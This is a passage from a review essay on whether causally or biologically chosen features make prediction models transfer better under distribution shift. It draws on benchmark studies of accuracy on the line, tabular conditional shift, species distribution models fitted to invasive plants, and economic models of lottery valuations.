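Suppose the deployment distribution weights people with diabetes twice as heavily as everyone else. Someone with a 40% risk in training has odds of 2 to 3. In deployment the odds are 4 to 3, a risk of 57%, so the best prediction changes from no to yes. The remark is therefore not true in general. If it were, overlap alone would keep the best classifier fixed, because any two distributions that cover the same combinations of inputs and outcome are positive reweightings of each other, with w = q/p.

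Even so, the remark may be nearly right for many tasks, because risk can change somewhat without changing the best yes-or-no prediction. If p is a person's risk in training, the best prediction changes from no to yes only when w(x, 1)/w(x, 0) exceeds (1 − p)/p. The ratio must exceed 9 at a risk of 10%, 4 at 20% and 1.5 at 40%. In the diabetes survey, the likely rates of 12.7% and 17.4% would give a ratio of about 1.45 for everyone if the difference were pure label shift. The best prediction would then change only for people with a training risk between about 41% and 50%. The estimated risks would be too low for everyone, but this would barely reduce accuracy.

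Proxies also make it more plausible that the weights depend on the inputs alone. Suppose the domains differ only in how common each combination of inputs x and unmeasured cause u is, so that the weights are w(x, u). If an analyst sees only x and y, the effective weight is the average of w(x, u) over training cases with those values. This average usually depends on y, because people with the same x but different outcomes tend to differ in u. If a feature reveals u exactly, the weights depend only on the inputs, and the best classifier in training is also the best in deployment. A noisy proxy provides part of this benefit. In the regression example, including X removed three quarters of the error that the shift in the mean of C₁ would otherwise have added.

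## Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that causal features are meant to survive?

Dropping a feature protects a model only if the feature would have become misleading in deployment. Nastl and Hardt may have found no benefit from causal selection because none of their 16 shifts made the dropped features misleading. Researchers have mostly studied this possibility with images, by comparing models rather than feature sets.

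### Accuracy on the line

If models differ mainly in how much they rely on a spurious correlation, and it becomes harmful in deployment, the models with higher in-domain accuracy should have lower out-of-domain accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the opposite on most of the datasets they tried. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train many models on the same domain, varying the type of model, its settings, the amount of data and the length of training.
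2. Measure each model's accuracy on new cases from that domain and on cases from another one.
3. Plot each model as a point, with both accuracies on the probit scale, Φ⁻¹(accuracy), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The probit scale turns 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, so it stretches differences near 100%. On this scale the points often fell close to a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

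| Training data | Deployment data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos of ten kinds of object) | A re-creation of the dataset | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | A re-creation of the dataset | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in other places | 66 | 0.881 |
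| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in other places | 63 | 0.536 |

Models usually lost accuracy in the new domain but kept roughly the same ranking. With longer training or more data, their accuracy in the two domains changed together, along the same line. An analyst who trusts this pattern can pick the model with the best in-domain accuracy and stop worrying about spurious correlations. Nastl and Hardt's main result follows the same pattern for feature sets, with the full set doing best in both domains.

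Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. One was Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue images from several hospitals. Models with 95% in-domain accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital.

### When a benchmark can expose spurious correlations

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the upward line to the choice of test data. They call a benchmark misspecified if models that rely on spurious correlations score at least as well under its shift as models that ignore them. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal such reliance, and conclude that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same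 researchers, describes one such condition, which is that the correlation between the non-causal features and the outcome must reverse in deployment or become weak enough relative to the noise.

How weak is weak enough can be worked out in a simple case. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that tells cows from camels partly by the background, because cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Let Y be 1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with equal numbers of each. Suppose that a model has a shape score C = Y + noise and a background score Z = bY + noise, where b is 1 in training and may differ in deployment. Both noise terms are independent and standard normal. If the model answers "cow" whenever C + kZ is positive, its deployment accuracy is

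Φ((1 + kb) / √(1 + k²)).

ERM with enough data will choose k = 1, the best value in training. Using the background then lowers deployment accuracy if (1 + b)/√2 is below 1, which means b below about 0.41:

| Background signal in deployment (b) | Accuracy with shape only | Accuracy with shape and background |
|---|---|---|
| 1, as in training | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| 0.5 | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| 0 | 84.1% | 76.0% |
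| −1, reversed | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The background can therefore lose half its signal and still be worth using. If the signal stays at 1 but the background becomes noisier, its noise variance must more than triple before the feature does harm.

The formula also predicts the shape of a plot of many models that differ only in k, between 0 and 1. Deployment accuracy is highest at k = b. If b is 1 or more, the points rise from left to right, and if b is 0 or less, they fall. If b is between 0 and 1, they rise and then fall.

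But the plot also depends on which models people train. Suppose the background is useless in deployment (b = 0), every model uses it with k = 1, and the models differ only in the strength m of their shape signal, so that C = mY + noise. Their probit accuracies are (m + 1)/√2 in-domain and m/√2 out-of-domain. These points fall exactly on an upward line, even though every model would do better in deployment if it ignored the background. So an upward line in an experiment does not prove that the benchmark is misspecified. Nastl and Hardt's design avoids this particular problem because they removed the features directly.

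Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, argue that earlier studies missed downward slopes because they trained too narrow a range of models. They took ten neural networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data, with ten random starts. They also trained thousands of variants with a penalty that pushes models to rely on different features. For most of the ten networks, the variants with the highest in-domain accuracy were not the best at the new hospital, and over part of the plot, accuracy there fell as in-domain accuracy rose. This downward slope disappeared when Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models trained for ten passes.

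They found downward slopes in four of five other datasets. These included a collection of scientific abstracts, with training and test data from different periods, and Waterbirds, an artificial dataset in which the link between birds and backgrounds reverses between training and testing.

### Which datasets pass

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked datasets from DomainBed, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and from WILDS, a set of ten datasets with real-world shifts. Most showed accuracy on the line, so they fail the test. A later study by Salaudeen and other colleagues indicates how clearly some of them fail. Across models, the correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy was 0.81 for PACS (recognising objects in sketches after training on photos, paintings and cartoons), 0.89 for Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras),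 0.85 for chest X-rays and 0.98 for CivilComments (detecting toxic online comments).

Waterbirds and ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits with artificial colours, both meet the condition because of how they were built. The colour's correlation with the label in ColoredMNIST is +90% in one domain, +80% in a second and −90% in a third. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) reports that standard methods kept high accuracy in the first two domains but did badly in the third. Adding a domain with a +70% correlation did not fix this, but adding one with a −80% correlation brought accuracy in the worst domain much closer to that in the others. For natural data, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues recommend looking for events that disrupt the usual correlations, such as a pandemic.

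This argument establishes what a benchmark can measure, but not how analysts should choose features. A method that ignores spurious features has an advantage by design on a benchmark selected because those features do harm. Success there would show that the method works when harmful shifts occur, but not how often they occur. A benchmark that fails the test still correctly measures accuracy in its own deployment domain, where the model with the extra features is more accurate. The audit covered images and text, so it provides no direct evidence that the shifts in TableShift are too mild.

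### Subsets where better models do worse

Even if the line slopes upwards for a whole domain, it may slope downwards for some of the cases in it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, search for such cases with a method called OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the training domains and record which deployment cases each model classifies correctly.
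2. Choose a subset size S, and give each deployment case j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust the weights to minimise r(s) + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)². Here r(s) is the correlation across models between in-domain accuracy and weighted accuracy on the deployment cases, both on the probit scale. The second term keeps the size of the subset close to S.
4. Recompute the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

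They count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of accuracy on the line. The largest subsets that met this standard were:

| Dataset | Models | Deployment cases | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects in photos from different collections) | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
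| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, a random subset of 50,000 images had a correlation of 0.85, while the 50,000 that OODSelect chose had one of −0.83.

Because the search uses the correct answers for the deployment cases, it could in principle find a downward slope in pure noise. Step 4 guards against this by using separate models for the final test. If errors were random, images on which the weaker models happened to succeed during the search would not favour weaker models in that test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final correlation. The conclusion also held when the search and the test used different families of neural network, although the strength of the correlations changed.

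However, they held out models, not images, so the result applies to these particular images, and the search gives no rule for recognising similar ones in advance. A stricter test would find the subset in half of the images, describe it in terms that do not require the correct answers, and check the description on the other half. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues took a step in this direction by examining who was in the X-ray subset. A category of lung-lining conditions made up 68% of it, against 61% of the full set, and there were significant differences in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. When they had AI models describe the subsets of ordinary photos, the descriptions were inconsistent.

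The shares in the table can include many images on which better models do no worse, because a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Suppose every model correctly classifies 900 of the 1,000 images in a subset, and on the other 100 a weak model gets 60 right and a strong one gets 40. Their accuracies on the subset are 96% and 94%, so the slope is still negative even though 90% of the images don't contribute to it. The search can enlarge its subsets with such images while barely changing the correlation. The 77% for X-rays is therefore not the share of patients for whom better models are less reliable.

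Mislabelled images are another possible explanation. If an X-ray has the wrong label, a better model is more likely to disagree with the label and so be marked wrong. This would produce a downward slope in new models too, even without a spurious correlation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues checked the images that models most often got wrong and found correlations near zero in small subsets. This is weak evidence against mislabelling, because if every model gets every image in a subset wrong, there is no variation to correlate. For the 5,000 to 7,500 hardest X-rays, the correlation was about −0.4.

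Vision-language models with no specific training on these tasks provide better evidence against mislabelling. Among these models, higher in-domain accuracy went with higher accuracy on the selected images, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better models in this group too, unless the whole group was close to guessing.

Running the search on new cases from the training domain would be a useful further control. Any imperfect feature misleads a model about some cases, even without a shift. For example, a cow on a beach is hard for a model that uses backgrounds, wherever the photo comes from. If the search found equally large subsets in-domain, they would be a sign of ordinary imperfection, not a failure to transfer. The abstract of the study's conference version makes the fairly modest claim that accuracy on the line "can be" an artefact of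 pooling different cases, where the preprint had "is often".

### Input shift and conditional shift in tables

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, asked directly whether tabular benchmarks contain conditional shift. They compare a model f_P, trained in domain P, with the best model of the same type for the deployment domain Q:

relative regret = E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_P(X))] / min_f E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))] − 1,

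where ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one. If the transferred model is wrong about 30% of deployment cases and the best model is wrong about 20%, the relative regret is 50%. Under pure covariate shift, with overlap and a flexible enough model, the regret is zero. The shift gap could still be large in that situation, because the new cases may be harder for any model.

Liu and colleagues first measured regret on five widely used benchmarks, training on the largest group by sex and race and testing on the smallest. It was small on all five. One of these benchmarks uses the same health survey as the diabetes task, which supports the suspicion that splitting that survey by race is a mild test. But a small regret only means that the best yes-or-no prediction barely changes, and the previous section showed that people's risks can change a good deal without affecting that prediction.

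They then assembled harder settings from census and traffic data, and used Cai and colleagues' method to divide each drop in accuracy between changes in the inputs and changes in P(Y | X). R² again measures how well in-domain accuracy predicts out-of-domain accuracy, here across 22 methods with 200 settings each:

| Outcome | Training → deployment | Drop in points | Share due to conditional shift | R² |
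|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Income above $50,000 | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe road accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
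| Income above $50,000 | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last setting artificially, by resampling people by age, because conditional shift dominated nearly all the natural examples. Accuracy on the line held fairly well in the two settings where changes in the inputs caused most of the drop, and poorly in the other five. But the taxi data, which had the largest share of conditional shift, had a higher R² than the accident data.

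These seven settings cannot show how common conditional shift is, because Liu and colleagues picked the deployment domains to cover a range of conditional shifts. They also report that conditional shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of the 169 pairs of domains with a drop above 8 points. But 169 is also the total number of possible pairs in the six natural settings, counting every alternative state, city or year, and the New York pair in the table had a drop of only 6.4 points, so it is unclear how many pairs had a drop above 8 points.

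The right choice of features also depends on why P(Y | X) changed. If a spurious feature's correlation with Y reversed, analysts should remove that feature. If an unmeasured cause became more or less common, removing features will not help, and they should look for a new feature to add. The decomposition does not separate these cases, but Liu and colleagues give an example of the second. They compared models fitted in California and Puerto Rico and found that the models disagreed most about college-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. They guessed that language explained this and added each person's English proficiency to the inputs. Accuracy in Puerto Rico rose from 71.8% to 79.7%.

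In California, the new feature raised accuracy only from 81.4% to 81.5%, so selecting features by in-domain accuracy would have given almost no reason to keep it. Proficiency in English plausibly affects income, so causal knowledge helped here, but it did so by adding a feature rather than removing any. The benefit also depended on where the models were applied. When Liu and colleagues applied the California models to South Dakota, the feature made no significant difference.

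### How often do harmful shifts occur?

Defenders of the existing benchmarks can reply that natural datasets contain mild shifts because most real shifts are mild. On this view, a correlation that holds across the domains where people will use a model is not spurious in any practical sense. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this view but answer that an average over a domain can hide harm to some of the people in it. That is a good reason to check results by subgroup but a weaker reason to drop a feature, since dropping it may lower overall accuracy by more than it raises accuracy for the subgroup.

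The reply assumes that benchmarks are a fair sample of deployments, which is doubtful. Tabular benchmarks usually need the same variables, recorded in the same way, in every domain. This tends to exclude changes in recording practice, which are among the shifts most likely to make a proxy misleading. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images, with showing that earlier image datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts. On the other side of the debate, Teney and colleagues admit that the frequency of downward slopes is hard to estimate, and they deliberately looked for examples.

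If a feature raises accuracy by g points in ordinary deployments and lowers it by l points in harmful ones, dropping it improves average accuracy only if the share of harmful deployments exceeds g/(g + l). In the example of cows and camels, using the background raises accuracy by 8.0 points when its signal is unchanged and lowers it by 34.1 when the signal reverses, so the threshold is 19%. If the signal merely disappears, using the background lowers accuracy by 8.1 points, and the threshold is about half of all deployments.

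Nastl and Hardt found no clear benefit from causal features in any of their 16 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample of deployments, this result would rule out, at 95% confidence, a benefit in more than about 17% of deployments. That 17% is slightly below the lower of these two thresholds. But researchers chose the tasks for a benchmark rather than at random, and the threshold is lower for a feature that adds less than the background does or does more harm when it fails.

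A large sample of deployments, selected without regard to their results, would settle the question. For each deployment, researchers would train models on all the features, on the arguably causal features, and on random subsets of the same size as the causal set, then compare their accuracy once the outcomes were known. A first version could use the census data from Liu and colleagues, with each state as a training domain and every other state as a deployment domain. That version would miss changes in how variables are recorded, so the sample would also have to include models that hospitals, banks and other organisations already use.

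## Do biologically chosen climate variables transfer better than the standard set?

Ecologists can test whether a model transfers by using plants and animals that people have introduced to new continents. A species distribution model predicts where a species can live. Analysts divide a region into grid cells, note where people have recorded the species, and fit a model that predicts presence from the local climate. They may then apply the model to another continent, to see where the species could invade, or to a future climate. Each continent or period is a domain, the climate variables are the inputs X, and presence is the outcome Y.

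Most of these models use bioclimatic variables, which are ready-made summaries of temperature and rainfall. The field's standard set has 19 of them, including annual mean temperature and rainfall in the warmest quarter of the year. The alternative is to pick a few variables that matter to the species for a known biological reason.

### Proximal variables

A proximal variable, such as winter cold that kills seedlings, acts directly on an organism's physiology. Elevation is not proximal, because it affects a plant mainly through temperature. Suppose a plant needs an annual mean temperature above 5 °C, and temperature falls by 6.5 °C per kilometre of height. The plant can grow up to about 1,080 metres in a region with a mean of 12 °C at sea level, and up to about 2,310 metres in a region with a mean of 20 °C at sea level. A model fitted to elevation in the cooler region would miss more than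 half of the plant's vertical range in the warmer one, whereas a model fitted to temperature would predict the correct limit in both.

Analysts often cannot tell which climate variables directly limit a plant species. If cold winters are also dry throughout its native range, the records cannot show whether cold or drought is the limit. A model built on the wrong one will still predict well there, but it will fail on a continent with cold, wet winters. Physiological experiments could identify the limiting variable, but researchers have tested few species, and maps of that variable may not exist.

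### Why invasions are a real test

Analysts can fit a model in a species' native range and then compare its predictions with the places where the species has since become established. The comparison is informative only if the species tolerates roughly the same climates in both. Biancolini, Broennimann and colleagues (2026), in *Global Patterns of Niche Changes in Alien Mammals*, checked this for 194 introduced mammals, making 337 comparisons between a native range and a range elsewhere. They measured two kinds of change:

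- Niche expansion is the share of the climates occupied in the new range that the species did not occupy at home.
- Niche unfilling is the share of the climates occupied at home that the species does not occupy in the new range.

Expansion and unfilling are both conditional shifts. Expansion was rare and small, while unfilling was common and large. Unfilling often means only that the species has not had time to spread, so a model that marks an empty cell as suitable may be correct. Models fitted in the native range with the 19 standard variables generally transferred well, but less well where expansion or unfilling was larger. Biancolini and colleagues did not compare these variables with a biological selection.

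### Ten ways to choose climate variables

Petitpierre, Broennimann and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting predictors to maximize the transferability of species distribution models*, did compare selections. They studied 50 plants that are native to Eurasia and have invaded North America, or the reverse. Of these, 38 have also reached Australia. They began with 27 variables describing temperature, rainfall and soil moisture, and tried ten strategies:

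| Strategy | Inputs | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| All variables | 27 | None |
| Known ecological variables | 8 | Common choices in earlier plant models |
| Random | 8 | 1,000 random draws, with scores averaged |
| Uncorrelated | 8 | 1,000 draws of one variable from each of eight correlated groups, with scores averaged |
| Important | 8 | The best predictor of the species in each group |
| Similar climate | 8 | Variables whose values in the invaded range mostly also occur in the native range |
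| Similar and uncorrelated | 8 | The most similar variable in each group |
| Consensus | 8 | The best average rank for importance and similarity in each group |
| Eight components | 8 | The first eight principal components of all 27 variables |
| Two components | 2 | The first two principal components |

The known ecological set contains mean temperature for the year, the warmest quarter and the coldest quarter; rainfall in the wettest quarter; an annual moisture index; and the seasonality of temperature, rainfall and moisture. For each set of inputs, Petitpierre and colleagues fitted a regression, boosted trees and MaxEnt (a popular method for data that record presences but not absences) in the native range only, then averaged their predictions.

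Petitpierre and colleagues used two scores that do not require confirmed absences. Sensitivity is the share of known presences that fall in cells the model marks as suitable, with a cut-off chosen in the native range. A model that marks the whole map as suitable scores 1, so sensitivity needs a second score. The Boyce index groups cells by predicted suitability and divides each group's share of the presences by its share of all cells. For example, a group with 30% of the presences and 10% of the cells has a ratio of 3. The index is the rank correlation between this ratio and predicted suitability. It runs from −1 to 1, and a random map scores about 0. They called a model transferable if its sensitivity was at least 0.8 and its Boyce index at least 0.7.

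In the native range, models with all 27 variables had the highest sensitivity. On the other northern continent they lost that lead, and two other strategies had the best averages on both scores:

| Strategy | Sensitivity, other northern continent | Boyce index, other northern continent | Sensitivity, Australia | Boyce index, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two components | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
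| Known ecological variables | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The strategies differed significantly on the northern continents but not in Australia, where the similar-climate variables had a sensitivity of 0.83.

This differs from Nastl and Hardt's result, in which the full set did at least as well as any causal selection in both domains. Accuracy on the line did not hold either, since scores in the native range correlated weakly or negatively with scores in the invaded range. But nearly all the native scores were high, and a correlation is hard to detect when one measure barely varies.

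### Biology or simplicity?

The random sets provide a control that Nastl and Hardt's main comparison lacked. Each contains eight variables, the same number as the known ecological set, but on average they transferred less well. The known set's advantage over all 27 variables therefore does not come only from having fewer variables.

Calling these variables "known" is generous, however, because Petitpierre and colleagues chose eight that ecologists commonly use and did not measure what limits each plant. Some of the same researchers had already used the eight variables in a 2012 study of the same 50 species, so the choice may not be fully independent of the test data.

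The two components are a bigger problem for the biological explanation because they involve no knowledge of plants. Each is a weighted sum of the standardised climate variables, and the two are uncorrelated. One mostly combined rainfall, moisture and seasonality, and the other combined heat with the contrast between coastal and inland climates. Together they kept 73% of the variation in climate. Eight components kept 98% and were also uncorrelated, but they transferred less well. The uncorrelated sets also showed no clear advantage over the random ones. The two components probably did well because a model with only two inputs has less room to fit details of the native range.

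Principal components can still discard useful information, as Maia Polo and Vicente warn, because they are computed without data on the species. They may have worked here because the main climate gradients are also the ones that matter to most plants. Petitpierre and colleagues also gained an advantage by computing the components from the climates of all three continents, which makes this a case of domain adaptation. This approach is reasonable for invasions because climate maps of the new continent already exist.

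The two-component models may have had higher sensitivity partly because simple models tend to draw a wide climatic envelope, which captures more of the known presences. The two leading strategies had equal Boyce indices, but the components gave bad results for only three species on the northern continents, compared with seven for the known variables.

Petitpierre and colleagues recommend principal components only when records are few and the variables are correlated in the same way in the new range. They prefer biologically chosen variables for a future climate, because rainfall and temperature may no longer change together. The native-to-invaded comparisons give some support to both choices but do not test whether each works better under the conditions they recommend it for.

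### The best set for each species

For 45 of the 50 species, at least one of about 2,000 candidate sets met the standard for transferability. Petitpierre and colleagues picked the best set by its scores in the invaded ranges, so the result shows that a suitable set usually exists, but not that analysts could have found it in advance. Some of the 2,000 would have scored well by luck. For the 38 species in Australia, a fairer test would have picked the set on the northern continent and scored it in Australia, but the search used scores from both continents.

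The winning set was a random draw for 39 of the 50 species, an uncorrelated draw for six and the two components for five. Random draws won so often largely because there were so many of them. If all the candidates had been equally good, each would have won for about one species in 2,000. The two components won for five in 50, so they were clearly an unusually good candidate, at least for these five plants, all native to North America. The known ecological set never won, but against 2,000 other sets, even a good one would usually lose to a set that did well by chance.

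Petitpierre and colleagues suggest that the variables in the best-performing sets may be more proximal. Rainfall seasonality appeared most often, while temperature variables had more influence on predictions when included. But inferring that a variable is proximal because it transferred assumes the link the study was testing. The physiological experiments they propose would provide separate evidence.

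### When more variables help

Čengić, Rost and colleagues (2020), in *On the importance of predictor choice, modelling technique, and number of pseudo‐absences*, found less reason to use a small set. They modelled 300 species of mammals, amphibians and freshwater fish with two, four, ten or all 19 standard variables. They also made a separate set for each species by removing redundant variables. A variable counted as redundant if the other variables explained more than 90% of its variation, which is equivalent to a variance inflation factor above 10.

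Models trained on some biomes or river catchments were tested on others. Performance generally rose with the number of variables, with the largest gain between two and four. Using all 19 variables was no better, or only marginally better, than using ten non-redundant ones, and the species-specific sets performed best. Those sets differed between species for statistical reasons, not because anyone had studied the animals' needs.

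These results are compatible with the success of two components. The two-variable set contained only annual mean temperature and annual rainfall, so it lost whatever the other 17 variables might have added, while two components summarize all 19. The test was also probably easier than a move to another continent, because the training and test biomes alternated within the area around each species' range. A model with many variables is less likely to be applied to unfamiliar combinations of climate there.

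Regos, Gagne and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of species traits and environmental predictors on performance and transferability*, examined transfer in time instead. They fitted models to counts of 27 bird species made in 2000 in a mountain park in north-west Spain, and predicted where the birds would be in 2010. The inputs were of three types, with three variables in each:

- climate, such as the maximum temperature of the warmest month;
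- land cover, given as the shares of scrub, forest and cropland;
- the growth of vegetation, which satellites measured through the year.

Combining the types improved predictions in both years. As with English proficiency in Liu and colleagues' income models, the benefit came from adding relevant information, not from removing a misleading variable. But the predictions for 2010 were still poor. The average ROC-AUC fell from 0.92 in cross-validation on the 2000 data to 0.62 at the same sites in 2010 and 0.60 at new ones. Fewer than a quarter of the species reached 0.7.

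Relevant variables therefore do not guarantee transfer. Regos and colleagues point to poor overlap as one likely reason. They calculated the climate variables separately for each year, and rainfall was very different in 2000 and 2010. Fires and farmland abandonment had also changed the landscape. Because they chose all three types of variables for their relevance to birds, the study provides little evidence about how a biological selection compares with an arbitrary one.

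### Simulating the plant

Another option is to put the biology into the model's equations. *Transferability of correlative and process‐based species distribution models revisited* (Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues, 2021) compared MaxEnt with TTR, a process-based model that simulates how a plant takes up resources and grows each month. Temperature, soil moisture, sunlight and soil nitrogen can each limit growth. In a Mediterranean climate, for example, the simulated plant may run short of water in summer and of light and warmth in winter. A standard variable such as rainfall in the warmest quarter is only a proxy for how these limits interact.

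They fitted the models to Australian plants and tested them on records of the same species from the rest of the world. The table gives the median ROC-AUC for each model:

| Model | Australia | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt, monthly variables | 0.992 | 0.594 |
| MaxEnt, 19 standard variables | 0.988 | 0.628 |
| TTR, standard version | 0.971 | 0.703 |
| TTR, with a detailed model of photosynthesis | 0.969 | 0.777 |

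The ranking outside Australia is the reverse of the ranking inside it. The Australian figures come from the training data, so they partly measure how closely each model fitted the cases it was trained on. The drop between the columns therefore overstates the shift gap.

The second row resulted from a dispute over the original 2020 comparison, which used only monthly variables for MaxEnt. According to Higgins and colleagues, Booth argued in a published letter that this was unfair because January is winter in one hemisphere and summer in the other, and that the standard variables avoid this problem. They replied that they had already renumbered the months to start from the winter solstice, except in a map used to choose sampling points. They corrected the map, added the standard variables, and enlarged the test from 46 species to 157.

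The reply answers the specific complaint about months. Switching to the standard variables raised MaxEnt's score outside Australia by 0.034, but the two versions of TTR still scored 0.075 and 0.149 higher. The reply is less convincing on Booth's broader point, that a better choice of variables would improve the correlative model. Booth had used a selected subset of the standard variables for one species, *Acacia saligna*, while Higgins and colleagues gave MaxEnt all 19. They argue that Booth's model missed suitable parts of Ethiopia, but one species is too little evidence to settle the question. They also acknowledge that the original data suited TTR and that other MaxEnt settings would have changed the results.

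A fuller comparison would give MaxEnt the known ecological variables or two principal components, which did well in the plant invasions. Until someone does this, the evidence favours process-based models over MaxEnt with many variables, but not over a carefully simplified correlative model.

### What validation in the native range misses

Analysts who want to predict an invasion have no records from the new range, so they usually select variables by cross-validation in the native range. They train models on part of the records, chosen at random, and keep the variables that best predict the rest. This can prove little about the variables, as Fourcade and colleagues show in *Paintings predict the distribution of species* (2018). They modelled 509 European species with real climate and terrain variables, and again with false variables derived from paintings. Most of the painting models scored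 well on standard measures, and some scored higher than models with real variables.

Paintings can pass this test because both species and colours form patches. Suppose a bird lives only in Spain, and a painting laid over the map of Europe is mostly red there. Red then predicts the bird in both the training records and the randomly held-out records, since the held-out records are also in Spain, often close to training records. But red wouldn't help find suitable habitat in South America. Real climate variables also vary smoothly across the map, so a variable with no effect on the species can pass the test in the same way.

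Holding out whole areas makes the test harder. Fourcade and colleagues found that, on average, it also made the evaluation better at distinguishing real variables from paintings used as predictors. They still advise great caution in interpreting the scores.

In *Assessing the Transferability of Species Distribution Models*, Matsui (2026) gave the same warning, based on real variables and a real change of continent. He trained MaxEnt on different combinations of continents and made 56 predictions for three invasive weeds, using the same eight variables as the known ecological set. ROC-AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.89 in cross-validation, and from 0.53, barely better than guessing, to 0.95 on the target continent. The correlation between cross-validation and target-continent scores was 0.12 for ROC-AUC and −0.07 for the Boyce index.

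A sensible set of variables can transfer very well or very badly. The choice of training continents made much of the difference. For each weed and target continent, the best combination had a Boyce index of at least 0.83, while in seven of the ten cases the worst was below 0.7. But the index can exaggerate failures. In 26 of the 56 predictions, the group of cells with the highest predicted suitability contained no known presences, but that group never had more than ten cells, so a few unsurveyed places could lower the score considerably.

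Matsui also asked whether success on one new continent predicts success on another. For 36 pairs of predictions, each pair made by one model for two continents, he correlated the higher score with the lower. The correlation was 0.63 for ROC-AUC and 0.43 for the Boyce index. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because sorting each pair creates a correlation by itself. If the two scores were unrelated and evenly spread between 0 and 1, the higher and lower scores would still have a correlation of 0.5.

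A third measure did better, with a correlation of 0.83. It compares the transferred model's map of a continent with the map from a second model trained on that continent's own records. Analysts could use it to choose between sets of variables before predicting an invasion, but only if the species is already established on another continent, with enough records there to train the second model.

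## When do predictors built on economic or physical theory transfer better?

Process-based species models, which predicted plants on new continents better than a statistical model with many variables, use theory in both their equations and their inputs. Theory can help a model transfer by reducing the number of parameters, by fixing the form of the relation between inputs and outcome, or by putting the inputs on a scale that works in every domain. A model can have one of these features without the others. For example, a straight-line model can have few parameters without being based on theory, and a neural network with 100,000 parameters can use inputs rescaled according to physical theory.

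Economic models of risk-taking combine few parameters with a fixed form. Climate researchers have mostly kept flexible networks and rescaled the inputs.

### Predicting what a lottery is worth

Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, predicted the certainty equivalents of lotteries, which are the sure payments a person considers just as good as the lotteries. The data come from 14 papers and cover 44 groups of experimental subjects, with 72 to 8,906 valuations per group, and each group is treated as a domain. The inputs are the two prizes, z₁ and z₂, and the probability p of winning z₁.

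Expected utility theory assumes that people value money along a curve v and average over the possible outcomes. The predicted valuation ŷ then satisfies

v(ŷ) = p·v(z₁) + (1 − p)·v(z₂).

For gains, Andrews and colleagues use v(z) = (z^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η), whose only parameter, η, is the strength of risk aversion. In cumulative prospect theory, people can misjudge probabilities. The model replaces p with the weight w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ) and uses separate curves for gains and losses, so it has four parameters.

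*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes such theories as restrictions on the rules an analyst may fit. Black-box methods allow nearly any rule. Andrews and colleagues used two such methods: a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and kernel regression, which relies on the valuations of similar lotteries.

When trained and tested within one group, both black boxes had lower errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. On average, prospect theory's error was 6% higher than the random forest's, and expected utility's was 21% higher. Imposing expected utility therefore made predictions worse even in the domain where it was fitted, probably because it doesn't allow for people misjudging probabilities. Adding separate curves for gains and losses didn't reduce the 21% gap, but also adding the parameter γ, which bends the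 probabilities, reduced it to 7%.

### Measuring transfer error

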